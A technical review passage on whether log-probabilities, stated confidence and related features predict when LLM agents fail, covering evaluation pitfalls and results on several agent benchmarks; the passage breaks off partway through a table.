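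The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones on two question sets. HotpotQA requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps.

| Model and test | Last step only | Mean of steps | Root mean square | SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.664 | 0.695 | 0.717 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3 70B, HotpotQA | 0.635 | 0.676 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
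| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| Llama 3 8B, StrategyQA | 0.554 | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.787 |
| Llama 3 70B, StrategyQA | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.629 | 0.783 |
| GPT-4o, StrategyQA | 0.710 | 0.711 | 0.723 | 0.809 |

Using all the steps helps a little, and the weights help a lot on StrategyQA, though that test had only 229 questions. It is less clear how much the log-probabilities contribute, because straying from the question is itself a sign of failure and the comparisons don't include the weights alone. The hand labels may not be essential, since a version that used the raw distances as weights reached 0.809 for Llama 3 70B on StrategyQA, higher than the trained version.

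UProp starts from information theory. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty about decision $y_t$, given only the task $x$, into two parts:

$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + I(y_t;\, y_{<t} \mid x)$$

The total uncertainty about a step is the sum of two terms. The first is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are known. The second is the mutual information between the step and those decisions, which is the uncertainty inherited from them. Suppose an agent picks one of two plans with equal probability, follows it deterministically, and the plans differ at step 2. The first term at step 2 is zero, so the log-probabilities there show complete certainty, but the second term is 0.69 nats, the entropy of a fair coin toss.

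Measuring exactly how much uncertainty a step inherits from earlier decisions would require following every decision the agent might have made. UProp instead samples ten runs, generating ten candidate decisions at each step and continuing the run from one of them. It assumes that the environment always responds the same way to the same decisions, and that similar decisions lead to similar next steps. The inherited uncertainty then depends only on how much the earlier candidates differed from the chosen one, which UProp measures by comparing their text. This comparison can miss differences in consequences. For example, commands to delete `log1` and `log2` are almost identical as text, but one of them may destroy the only copy of a file.

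By the chain rule, the entropy of a whole run is the sum of the first terms alone. Adding the inherited terms counts the choice of plan again at every later step that depends on it, so the total is larger than the entropy Duan and colleagues say it converges to. The total makes more sense as a score that gives extra weight to early choices.

UProp has some success as a score. On AgentBench's operating-system tasks, such as finding a file on a Linux machine, its average AUROC over five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best single-step measure averaged over steps. On StrategyQA the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Leaving out the inherited term lowered AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points, depending on the model. However, UProp has to sample about 2,000 decisions for a 20-step task instead of 20, and a task can't be rerun ten times if it includes a step that can't be undone,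 such as sending an email.

### Forecasts over as many as 50 steps

Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can forecast their own success during a run. The experiment covers four models and three tasks: HotpotQA, the question chains and ALFWorld. It uses stated confidence throughout and no logprobs, so it bears on log-probabilities only indirectly. (Oh and colleagues did test log-probabilities on τ²-bench, with mixed results.)

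On HotpotQA and ALFWorld, the agent wrote down at every step its confidence in the current action and the probability that the whole task would succeed. Trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), a metric proposed for scoring the forecasts of task success, is ordinary ECE applied to pairs of a forecast at a checkpoint and the final outcome of that run. Here every step was a checkpoint. A baseline for comparison was fitted to predict success from the step number alone.

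| Model and task | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA (up to 6 steps) | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld (up to 50 steps) | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld (up to 50 steps) | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The agents' forecasts were not consistently better than the step-number baseline. On HotpotQA, Qwen's small advantage in AUROC is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On the same 300 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its successes above its failures better than the baseline did, but its TC-ECE was 0.248, more than 0.2 worse than the baseline's. On ALFWorld, the baseline did better on both measures for both models.

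The step number predicts the outcome well on ALFWorld because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue to the limit. For the same reason, successful runs supply only 11% of checkpoints, although 32% of runs succeed. Llama's stated chance of success rose during a run, from about 0.6 in the first ten steps to more than 0.8 in the last ten, so its high forecasts came mostly from late in failing runs. That could push AUROC below 0.5 (Llama's was 0.293) even if the forecasts ranked runs correctly at any given step.

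Pooling all the checkpoints also hid a large drift in calibration. The next table shows this drift for Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA. The last column shows how many percentage points the forecasts were above the success rate after recalibration with a single curve for all steps.

| Step | Runs that reached it | Mean stated chance of success | Share that succeeded | Excess after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
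| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −7 |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +1 |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +26 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +32 |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +41 |

Recalibration cut the pooled TC-ECE from 0.125 to a nearly perfect 0.028, but the forecasts were still far too high from step 4 onwards, when the runs still in progress were the ones going badly. Few runs lasted that long, so these late errors hardly affected the pooled figure.

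The same drift appeared in the other models. Gemini's overconfidence grew from 0.245 early in a run to 0.608 late in it, though the late figure is based on only 13 checkpoints. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B went from underconfident by 0.117 in the first ten steps to overconfident by 0.420 in the last ten, and Llama's overconfidence rose from 0.301 to 0.832. Both models remained underconfident about their individual actions even as their overconfidence about the whole task grew. Near the end, Qwen was underconfident about its actions by 0.311.

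Training can correct some of this miscalibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used reinforcement learning on ALFWorld to reward an agent when the confidence it stated at each step matched the final outcome. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence indicated which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was a much weaker guide to which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

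## How to test whether log-probabilities predict failure

An agent's confidence can indicate which tasks it will probably fail without indicating which attempt at a task will fail. A test that mixes these two abilities can make a logprob score look far more useful than it is, and several other mistakes have the same effect. A careful test follows this order:

1. Run the agent on many tasks, several times each, and store the logprob of every token it writes.
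2. Label each run as a success or failure with a check that doesn't depend on the model.
3. Before looking at the labels, choose which tokens to count and how to combine them into one logprob score.
4. Split the data by task, so that no task supplies runs for both fitting and testing.
5. On the test runs, measure AUROC, Brier score, expected calibration error (ECE), and the success rate that remains when the system abstains on its least confident runs.
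6. Compare the results with baselines that ignore the logprobs.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) follows most of these steps with three open coding models. One of its benchmarks has 200 Linux command-line tasks, each limited to 10 turns. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 67 of them (33.5%) and failed 133. Many agent benchmarks have 200 tasks or fewer.

### Running the agent

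It helps to store not only the logprob of each chosen token but also the most probable alternatives, the boundaries between turns, the sampling settings and the reason each run ended, because later checks require all of these.

The test should use the same temperature the agent will use in practice. Mammen and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a low logprob means the model spread its probability over several tokens. With sampling, a low logprob can also mean that an unlikely token was drawn at random. A score that predicts failure on greedy runs may therefore predict it less well on sampled ones. Greedy decoding also gives essentially one run per task, so it can't be used to compare different attempts at the same task.

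In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) recorded one greedy run and three sampled runs per task, and tested every score against the outcome of the greedy run. That suits scores based on agreement between runs, but a logprob score should always be tested against the outcome of the run that produced it.

### Labelling the runs

The most dependable labels of success or failure come from programs. The grader for τ²-bench, for example, replays an agent's tool calls in a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the correct final state. Programs can also be wrong. Mammen and colleagues dropped 19 database tasks because the reference answers were malformed or inconsistent.

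Some tasks need a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether the agent succeeded. On 40 of the 114 retail tasks in τ²-bench, the result can depend on how GPT-4.1 judges the transcript. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to compare agents' answers to research questions with reference answers.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's errors at worst pull AUROC towards 0.5 if they are unrelated to the score, but push AUROC consistently in one direction if they share a cause with the score. Answer length is a common shared cause. Suppose half of an agent's answers are long and half are short, and 60% of each are correct. A score that depends only on length, and is higher for short answers, has an AUROC of 0.5. If the judge wrongly fails a quarter of the correct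 long answers, the measured AUROC rises to 0.575, although the score still contains no information about correctness.

Santilli and colleagues found this effect in question answering. When answers were graded by word overlap with a reference answer, answer length performed comparably to real uncertainty measures, but it ranked last when a language model graded the answers. Language-model judges also agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers. Using a judge is riskier when the same model also produces the confidence score, because its errors in the two roles may be related. It is sensible to check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand.

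### Choosing the tokens and the score

Many agents end a run by writing a short command such as "submit". A run that hits the turn limit never contains this command, so a score that includes the command's tokens partly measures whether the run ended normally. Mammen and colleagues exclude the command because it comes after the agent has finished its solution. Similarly, when Bouchard and Chauhan ask a model to assess its own run, they cut the transcript at the agent's last action so that a customer's reply can't reveal the outcome.

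Researchers don't agree on which of the remaining tokens to use. Mammen and colleagues average the probabilities of everything else the agent writes, including its reasoning, while Bouchard and Chauhan use only the tokens in each action or message to the user.

The method of combining turns can matter even more. For Qwen3.5-9B on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan multiplied the token probabilities within each turn. The average of these products over all turns had an AUROC of 0.73, while the product for the first turn alone had an AUROC of 0.23. Anyone who saw the second result could reverse the score and report 0.77. Researchers therefore need to fix the score's formula and direction before seeing the results.

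### Fitting and measuring

AUROC requires no fitting, so it is best to compute it from the raw score. The Brier score and ECE require probabilities, which come from a curve fitted to labelled runs. Applying different curves to different parts of the data and then pooling the outputs can change the ranking, especially when the signal is weak. For this reason, Raghu and colleagues split their data into only two halves.

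Mammen and colleagues used nested cross-validation, which prevents the test data from influencing any choices. They divided the runs into five parts and tested on each in turn, using cross-validation within the other four to select the settings with the best Brier score. If a task has several runs, they must all go in the same part.

A fitted calibration curve can give a useless score an excellent ECE. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python tasks, the fitted logprob score had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of only 0.520. Its Brier score was 0.230, slightly worse than the 0.229 from always guessing the model's success rate of 35.6%.

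The abstention curve is easier to interpret. It plots the success rate of the remaining runs against the share dropped, with runs dropped in order of score, least confident first. With 67 successes in 200 runs, dropping half at random leaves a success rate of about 33.5%, while a score that ranked every success above every failure would leave 67%. In one of Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, dropping the least confident runs left a lower success rate than dropping runs at random.

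### Sampling error

Even an uninformative score rarely has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. With $S$ successes and $F$ failures, its standard deviation around 0.5 is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{S + F + 1}{12\,S\,F}}$$

For 67 successes and 133 failures, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{201}{12 \times 67 \times 133}} \approx 0.043$$

With 200 tasks, about 95% of uninformative scores would have an AUROC between 0.415 and 0.585. An AUROC of 0.55 is therefore not enough to show that log-probabilities predict failure, since chance alone produces a result at least that far from 0.5 about a quarter of the time. A test needs roughly 1,200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.55 at the 5% significance level.

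Testing many scores makes it more likely that one will appear to predict failure by chance. If someone tests 30 unrelated, uninformative scores on these 200 runs, the best will have an AUROC of about 0.59 on average. Li and colleagues computed 30 scores, from five measures and six ways of combining steps, and their main table shows the best combination for each measure. Their strongest results are much too high for selection to explain, and the 30 scores overlap, which reduces the effect of selection. Small differences between the measures are less reliable. Choosing a score on one set of tasks and testing it once on another avoids this problem.

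To compare two scores, a researcher can draw tasks at random with replacement, compute both AUROCs on the same draw, and repeat this many times. The spread of the differences shows whether the gap could be due to chance. The draws should be of tasks rather than individual attempts, because several attempts at one task provide less information than the same number of attempts at different tasks. Bouchard and Chauhan compared the best score based on agreement among runs with the best score based on the model's self-assessment in this way, using 50 airline tasks. The gap was clearly different from zero for only one of five models.

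### Comparing runs of the same task

Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce a high AUROC even if the score contains no information about individual runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempts two bug fixes ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. If every run gets its task's failure rate as a score, the AUROC for predicting failure over the 20 runs is 0.90. But all attempts at the same task get the same score, so the score can't indicate which of them will fail.

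When a dataset has hundreds of tasks, almost every pair of one successful and one failed run comes from two different tasks. Such pairs made up more than 99.9% of the total in the data Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed. On one dataset, a score based only on how often the agent failed its other attempts at the same task reached an AUROC of 0.945.

The control is to compare successes and failures only within a task. For task $u$, let $A_u$ be the AUROC among its runs, and $n_u$ the number of pairs of one success and one failure (successes times failures). The within-task AUROC is the average of the $A_u$, weighted by these pairs:

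$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_u n_u A_u}{\sum_u n_u}$$

Any score that is constant within each task has a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5, even if its AUROC over all tasks is high. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) rebuilt a published method that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its reasoning will reach the right answer. After four tokens, the method's AUROC was 0.849 over all problems but 0.496 within problems.

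The control uses only tasks on which the agent both succeeds and fails, so it requires repeated runs. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability $q$, the chance that $r$ runs include both outcomes is $1 - q^r - (1-q)^r$. For a task with a 10% success rate, that is 34% with four runs and 65% with ten. Suppose an agent runs 200 tasks four times each, and 80 of them split into two successes and two failures. By Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' formula, the AUROC of an uninformative score under this control then has a 95% range of 0.5 ± 0.07. This estimate takes 800 runs, yet it is only slightly more precise than an ordinary AUROC from 200 single runs.

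For the ordinary AUROC, the difficulty baseline should score each run by the success rate of the task's other runs, so that a run's own outcome doesn't help predict itself. The within-task comparison should instead use the average over all of the task's runs, because leaving out each run's own outcome gives every failure a higher predicted chance of success than every success. If six of ten runs succeed, for example, each successful run has five successes among the other nine, and each failed run has six.

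If each task has only one run, the next best option is a baseline computed from the question alone. Bulut's baseline used the problem's topic, its official difficulty level, simple counts such as text length, and the identity of the model. A logprob score that can't improve on such a baseline may only be measuring how hard the task is. Such a score can still help decide which tasks to send to a person, but it doesn't justify stopping one run and starting another.

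### Run length and step number

Failed runs are often longer than successful ones, and the sum or minimum of a run's logprobs tends to fall as the run gets longer, so a score based on either may predict failure only because it reflects length. A logprob score should therefore be compared with simple counts, such as the turns and tool calls Bouchard and Chauhan used as baselines. The within-task control doesn't remove this problem, because failed attempts at the same task can also be longer. One direct check is to fit a model that predicts success from length, then add the logprob score and see whether predictions on new tasks improve.

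A run's final length can also leak into a test of early warnings. A checkpoint at 25% of a run falls at step 2 of an 8-step run and step 10 of a 40-step run, so placing it requires the final length, which isn't known during the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that a published failure monitor had an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn that covered a similar amount of each run. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614. Li and colleagues also measure progress as a share of final length, so their curves don't show what a monitor would achieve at any particular step.

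Measuring at fixed steps introduces a different bias, because short runs have already ended by the later checkpoints. AUROC might rise from step 1 to step 10 only because the set of runs has changed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked for this by following one group of runs that all lasted at least ten turns.

### Forecasts made partway through a run

A monitor that can stop a run early needs a forecast at every step. Raghu and colleagues propose a score for the whole series. Let $F_t$ be the forecast at step $t$ that the task will eventually succeed. The true chance, $q_t$, is the share of successes one would get by continuing the run from that point many times. Their trajectory proper score (TPS) is

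$$\mathrm{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,S(F_t, Y)$$

where $S$ is a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, and the weights $w_t$ are positive and fixed in advance. The best expected total comes only from forecasting $q_t$ at every step.

By default the weights fall steadily, so early forecasts count most. For a three-step run they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the weighted squared error is 0.11 if the run succeeds and 0.48 if it fails.

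Averaging the forecasts before computing a single Brier score can reward exaggeration. Suppose the true chance of success is 50% at step 1 and moves to either 70% or 30% at step 2. Accurate forecasts would average 60% or 40%. Exaggerating the step 2 forecast to 90% or 10% would bring the average to 70% or 30%, which matches the true chance at step 2 and gets a better expected Brier score.

The weights can cause a similar problem when runs differ in length. Raghu and colleagues scale them to add up to 1 within each run, so step 1 counts for more in a short run than in a long one. Suppose half the runs succeed, and successes take 9 steps while failures take 29. Step 1 then has a weight of 0.2 in a success and 0.067 in a failure, so the forecast with the best expected score at step 1 is a 75% chance of success, although the true chance is 50%. Their proof assumes a fixed number of steps, which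 excludes this case. Weights that depend only on the step number avoid the problem.

Step limits leave some outcomes unknown. In a simulated online shop, 145 of the 308 runs Raghu and colleagues analysed reached the limit of 30 steps. These runs are failures if the question is whether the agent finishes within the limit, but nobody knows whether it would have succeeded with more time. Dropping them would probably remove many of the harder tasks. Raghu and colleagues instead score each unfinished run as both a success and a failure, and weight the two by the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded from the point where it stopped. When no estimate is available, they set that chance to zero. The run then counts as a failure, so the scoring favours forecasts of success within the limit over forecasts of eventual success.

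This method assumes that the limit is unrelated to how a run is going, so it doesn't cover runs that a monitor stopped because they looked likely to fail. Raghu and colleagues also excluded 192 runs that ended when the agent wrote a command the software couldn't read. Those runs are failures for a user who needs the task done, so they belong in the test.

### Whether an unlikely token caused the failure

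A score can predict failure even if the unlikely tokens did no harm. An agent given an impossible task may write many unlikely tokens and fail, and changing any one of them wouldn't help. Testing whether a token caused a failure requires restoring the agent's context and environment to the moment before the token, then continuing the run many times. The model should choose the token freely in some continuations, be forced to use the unlikely token in others, and be forced to use the most likely alternative in the rest.

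Suppose a customer-service agent opens the wrong passenger's booking, a choice with a 20% probability, and the run fails. The table shows two patterns that resampling might reveal.

| Starting point | Success rate if the choice caused the failure | Success rate if it was only a symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the choice | 69% | 5% |
| After choosing the wrong passenger | 5% | 5% |
| After choosing the right passenger | 85% | 5% |

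If these are the only two options, the top row is the average of the other two rows, weighted by the probability of each choice. Having the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 30% takes about 90 continuations from each starting point. Resampling at ordinary tokens in the same run also helps show whether the unlikely token had an unusually large effect.

Bulut used resampling to test the claim that written reasoning contains breakthroughs after which a solution suddenly becomes likely. He cut two small models' reasoning on 89 mathematics problems at various points and had the models continue from each point with a fixed token limit. Many apparent breakthroughs occurred only because the remaining work could now fit within the limit. Bulut therefore compared the continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of the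 178 combinations of problem and model still showed a breakthrough that a moderately longer fresh attempt couldn't match.

Tests on agents also need to control for the number of steps left. Under a 30-step limit, a continuation from step 25 has less time to recover from mistakes than one from step 5, so it may fail more often even if nothing went wrong between those steps.

The token substitutions in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* are a test of this kind for written reasoning. Bouchard and Chauhan tried a partial version with an agent on airline tasks, keeping the transcript fixed and resampling only GPT-4o mini's next action. This measures how often the agent would have acted differently, but not whether a different action would have made the task succeed, which requires continuing each run to the end.

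## What experiments on agents have found

Researchers have tested log-probabilities on agents that call tools, answer questions, write code, serve customers and plan laboratory work. The raw probabilities overstated the chance of success, often by a wide margin. Averages over a run ranked successes above failures weakly at best, with AUROCs between about 0.45 and 0.70. Models that combine many features of a run did better, but part of their advantage may come from run length and task difficulty.

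### Single tool calls

Subramani and colleagues gave three small Llama models English requests that each needed one of 50 tools, such as a weather forecast or a date calculator. The models wrote each tool call at temperature 0. Each call's confidence score was the product of its token probabilities, excluding formatting tokens such as fixed labels, which made the score noisier.

The product was clearly miscalibrated on 750 test requests. The table gives its smooth ECE, which uses a smooth curve instead of bins. The other columns show the points earned per 100 requests when a correct call earns 1 point and an error loses either 1 or 9. The agent acts only when its confidence is above the threshold for that penalty.

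| Model | Smooth ECE, raw | Error costs 1: raw | Recalibrated | MICE | Error costs 9: raw | Recalibrated | MICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.184 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 10.0 | −32.3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.229 | −12.9 | 1.7 | 7.2 | −57.9 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.312 | −20.9 | 0 | 7.1 | −152.8 | 0 | 1.3 |

The "recalibrated" columns show the better of two standard methods for correcting the raw product. When an error loses 9 points, both methods score exactly the same as never calling a tool. Recalibration stopped the losses but evidently did not isolate a useful group of calls that were right more than 90% of the time.

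The raw product still contained some information about which calls were right. At a cost of 1 point per error, using it scored better for all three models than executing every call would have. Results for a third setting, in which errors cost almost nothing, imply that the models got roughly 42%, 32% and 31% of their calls right, so executing every call would lose about 16, 37 and 38 points per 100 requests.

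MICE, the method the researchers propose, also uses the model's internal activations. It measures how closely the text that each intermediate layer would have produced resembles the final call, then gives these similarities and the raw product to a classifier. The random forest version in the table was the only method that earned points for all three models at the higher penalty, though it earned few.

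Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from how the calls were labeled. A call counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference call, so a valid call with differently worded arguments would count as an error. GPT-3.5 Turbo had also helped produce the reference calls.

ProbeCal, a 2024 method from Liu, Dou and colleagues, was an earlier attempt to calibrate tool-using agents. Mammen and colleagues group ProbeCal and MICE with methods that mostly assess a single turn rather than whether the whole task will succeed.

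### Agents that answer questions

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* has the broadest test of whole runs. Its agents answer questions by writing short Python programs that can search the web and do calculations. The eight benchmarks include SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science, here without its multiple-choice options), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in many subjects) and GAIA. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the final answers and agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample.

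The researchers used six models that return logprobs but compared all six only on SimpleQA. The figures below appear to come from GPT-4.1. The first score is the average confidence of the tokens in the agent's last step. The last two columns give results for the paper's own method, a model fitted to 48 features of each run.

| Benchmark | Last step, ECE | Last step, AUROC | Whole run, AUROC | Stated confidence, AUROC | 48 features, ECE | 48 features, AUROC |
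|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.692 | 0.655 | 0.068 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.649 | 0.593 | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.686 | 0.604 | 0.551 | 0.614 | 0.031 | 0.644 |
| GAIA | 0.382 | 0.607 | – | – | 0.142 | 0.686 |

Last-step confidence was badly calibrated on the three harder benchmarks. For example, one GAIA question asked for the maximum length of an animal in a National Geographic video, according to an aquarium's website. The agent answered 1.3 metres with a last-step confidence of 0.927, but the correct answer was 1.8 metres. The fitted model lowered the confidence to 0.276.

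Averaging over the whole run ranked answers better than averaging over the last step on GPQA, worse on Humanity's Last Exam and about equally well on SimpleQA.

### The 48-feature model

The fitted model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$, adds the results to a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j x_j)}}$$

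One version keeps all 48 features. The other, used in the table above, drops features that add little, keeping about 23 on GPQA, 8 on Humanity's Last Exam and 5 on GAIA. With 100 to 400 training runs from SimpleQA, logistic regression had lower and steadier errors than neural networks given the raw sequence of log-probabilities.

The features fall into four groups. To compare the groups, the researchers pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks and fitted a separate model to each group.

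| Features | Number | Example | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change between steps | 19 | Average rise in confidence from one step to the next | 0.794 |
| First and last steps | 14 | Average confidence in the last step | 0.823 |
| Steadiness | 10 | Average spread of token confidence within a step | 0.828 |
| Length | 5 | Number of steps, average tokens per step | 0.783 |
| All | 48 | | 0.843 |

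The length features alone reach 0.783, although they contain no log-probabilities. Length probably contributes even more than this, because some features in the other groups also depend on it. For example, one measure of steadiness divides each token's confidence by the step's total and takes the entropy of the resulting shares. If all $n$ tokens in a step have the same confidence, this entropy is exactly $\ln n$, which is 3.9 for 50 tokens and 6.2 for 500. This entropy, averaged over a run's steps, was among the five most important features more often than any other feature.

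Pooling runs across benchmarks also makes the model look better than it is on a typical benchmark. When calculated separately for each of the seven benchmarks, the smaller version's AUROC averaged 0.72, ranging from 0.64 on Humanity's Last Exam to 0.82 on MATH500. The pooled figure is higher partly because some benchmarks are much harder than others, so a model can score well by identifying which benchmark a run came from.

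The paper proves that adding features of the run to last-step confidence can't make the best possible forecast worse, but the proof doesn't cover a model fitted to a few hundred runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, the version with all 48 features had a Brier score of 0.098, worse than the 0.090 of the version with fewer features.

### How much comes from the base rate

The fitted model cut expected calibration error (ECE) on Humanity's Last Exam from 0.686 to 0.031, its most striking result. Almost all of that improvement could come from learning that the agent usually fails.

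The published scores allow a rough estimate of how often it succeeds. If every answer is overconfident by about the same amount, the Brier score is approximately the squared ECE plus the uncertainty term, where $b$ is now the base rate:

$$\mathrm{BS} \approx \mathrm{ECE}^2 + b(1-b)$$

Last-step confidence had a Brier score of 0.561, and $0.561 - 0.686^2$ is 0.090, which gives a base rate of about 10%. A constant forecast of 10% would therefore have a Brier score of about 0.09 and an ECE of 0. The fitted model's AUROC of 0.644 indicates some ability to rank runs, but its Brier score, also 0.090, was not noticeably better than the constant forecast's.

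A transfer experiment supports this explanation. The researchers fitted the smaller version on MMLU-Pro, a harder variant of MMLU, and applied it unchanged to Humanity's Last Exam, where its AUROC was 0.645 and its ECE was 0.504. Fitting it on the exam itself improved only the scale of the forecasts, lowering ECE to 0.031 while AUROC stayed almost the same at 0.644.

The base rate also explains why temperature scaling failed. It reduced the ECE of last-step confidence only to 0.436. A temperature can pull a confidence of 80% down towards 50% but never below it, so it can't bring forecasts near a success rate of 10%.

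The GPQA results are better evidence that the features are useful. The fitted model had a Brier score of 0.213, while a constant forecast would have scored roughly 0.23.

### Transfer to other tasks

A model fitted on one benchmark sometimes works on another. The smaller version fitted on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 and an AUROC of 0.732 on HotpotQA, slightly better than a model fitted on HotpotQA. On GPQA it did much worse, with an ECE of 0.304 and an AUROC of 0.629, compared with 0.102 and 0.706 for a model fitted on GPQA. With all 48 features, the transferred model's ECE was 0.435.

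The researchers attribute the failure on GPQA to different patterns of uncertainty, and the lower AUROC suggests they are partly right. But the success rates also differ. By the same rough calculation, they are near 80% on SimpleQA and below 40% on GPQA, so forecasts fitted to SimpleQA would be far too high for GPQA.

With GPT-4o, the same transfer from SimpleQA to GPQA had an ECE of only 0.110 to 0.146, perhaps because the model's success rates on the two benchmarks were closer together. But its AUROC was about 0.58, lower than with GPT-4.1. A developer who checked only calibration would have concluded that the transfer worked only with GPT-4o.

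The researchers also fitted a "General Agent Calibrator" on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA. Its ECE of 0.118 was the best on that benchmark, but its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 it would get by predicting a 50% chance of success every time. Fitting directly on GAIA gave a better Brier score (0.233) and a higher AUROC (0.686 against 0.647), though with only 165 tasks, chance could easily produce that difference in AUROC.

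### Coding agents

Mammen and colleagues tested the 48 features independently on three small open coding models. They used the 200 command-line (Bash) tasks, 1,014 SQL database questions and 971 Python exercises, and checked the results with programs. The simplest score was the average token probability over a run.

They also tested two methods that use the model's internal activations. Latent Trajectory Dynamics uses 28 features to summarize how the activations change from one point in the run to the next. The Action Representation Probe takes the final layer's activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run and reduces them to 64 numbers. All four methods end in a logistic regression. The table gives their AUROCs.

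| Model and benchmark | Success rate | Mean token probability | 48 features | Latent Trajectory Dynamics | Action Representation Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
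| Qwen 7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

Mean token probability had the lowest AUROC in every row. Given the number of tasks, it was clearly above chance in only four of the nine settings: all three with Qwen 14B, and SQL with Qwen 7B. DeepSeek's AUROC on SQL was below chance, at 0.454, but this doesn't necessarily mean that confident runs failed more often, because pooling forecasts from separately fitted curves can distort the ranking when a signal is this weak.

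Mean token probability was the weakest score, but it had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the four methods in four settings, including DeepSeek on Python. This happened because its fitted curves assigned the base rate to nearly every run.

The 48 features improved the ranking in every setting, so the gain in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* was not limited to that paper's data. But for Qwen 7B on Bash, their AUROC was only 0.575, and their Brier score of 0.221 was worse than the 0.211 from always forecasting the base rate. The comparison also has no baseline that uses only step and token counts, so length could explain some of the improvement here too.

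Across the nine settings, the better of the two activation methods reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84, and in eight of them that method was the Action Representation Probe. The activations therefore seem to contain information about success that a summary of token probabilities doesn't capture. Each task had only one run, though, so the probe's scores may partly reflect how easy a task is rather than whether a run is going wrong. The probe adds less than 0.05 milliseconds of computation per prediction, but it requires access to the model's weights.

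### Customer-service agents

Oh and colleagues studied the uncertainty of agents on τ²-bench using GPT-4.1, which returns logprobs, and Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model. Small open models did too badly on the benchmark to be useful for the study. Each agent attempted 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks once, at temperature 0.

The main score was the mean negative log-probability of the tokens in each turn, averaged over turns. Its AUROC was 0.597 on retail and 0.624 on telecom for GPT-4.1, and 0.469 and 0.645 for Kimi K2.5. Only GPT-4.1's telecom result was statistically distinguishable from chance. Kimi K2.5's higher telecom figure is weak evidence because the agent solved 96.5% of those tasks and failed only about four.

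In *TRACER*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested three other models on the same benchmark and added its 50 airline tasks. Both teams measured token entropy and stated confidence, so the table shows their AUROCs side by side. The last column is for TRACER, the second team's own method.

| Model and domain | Token entropy | Stated confidence | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
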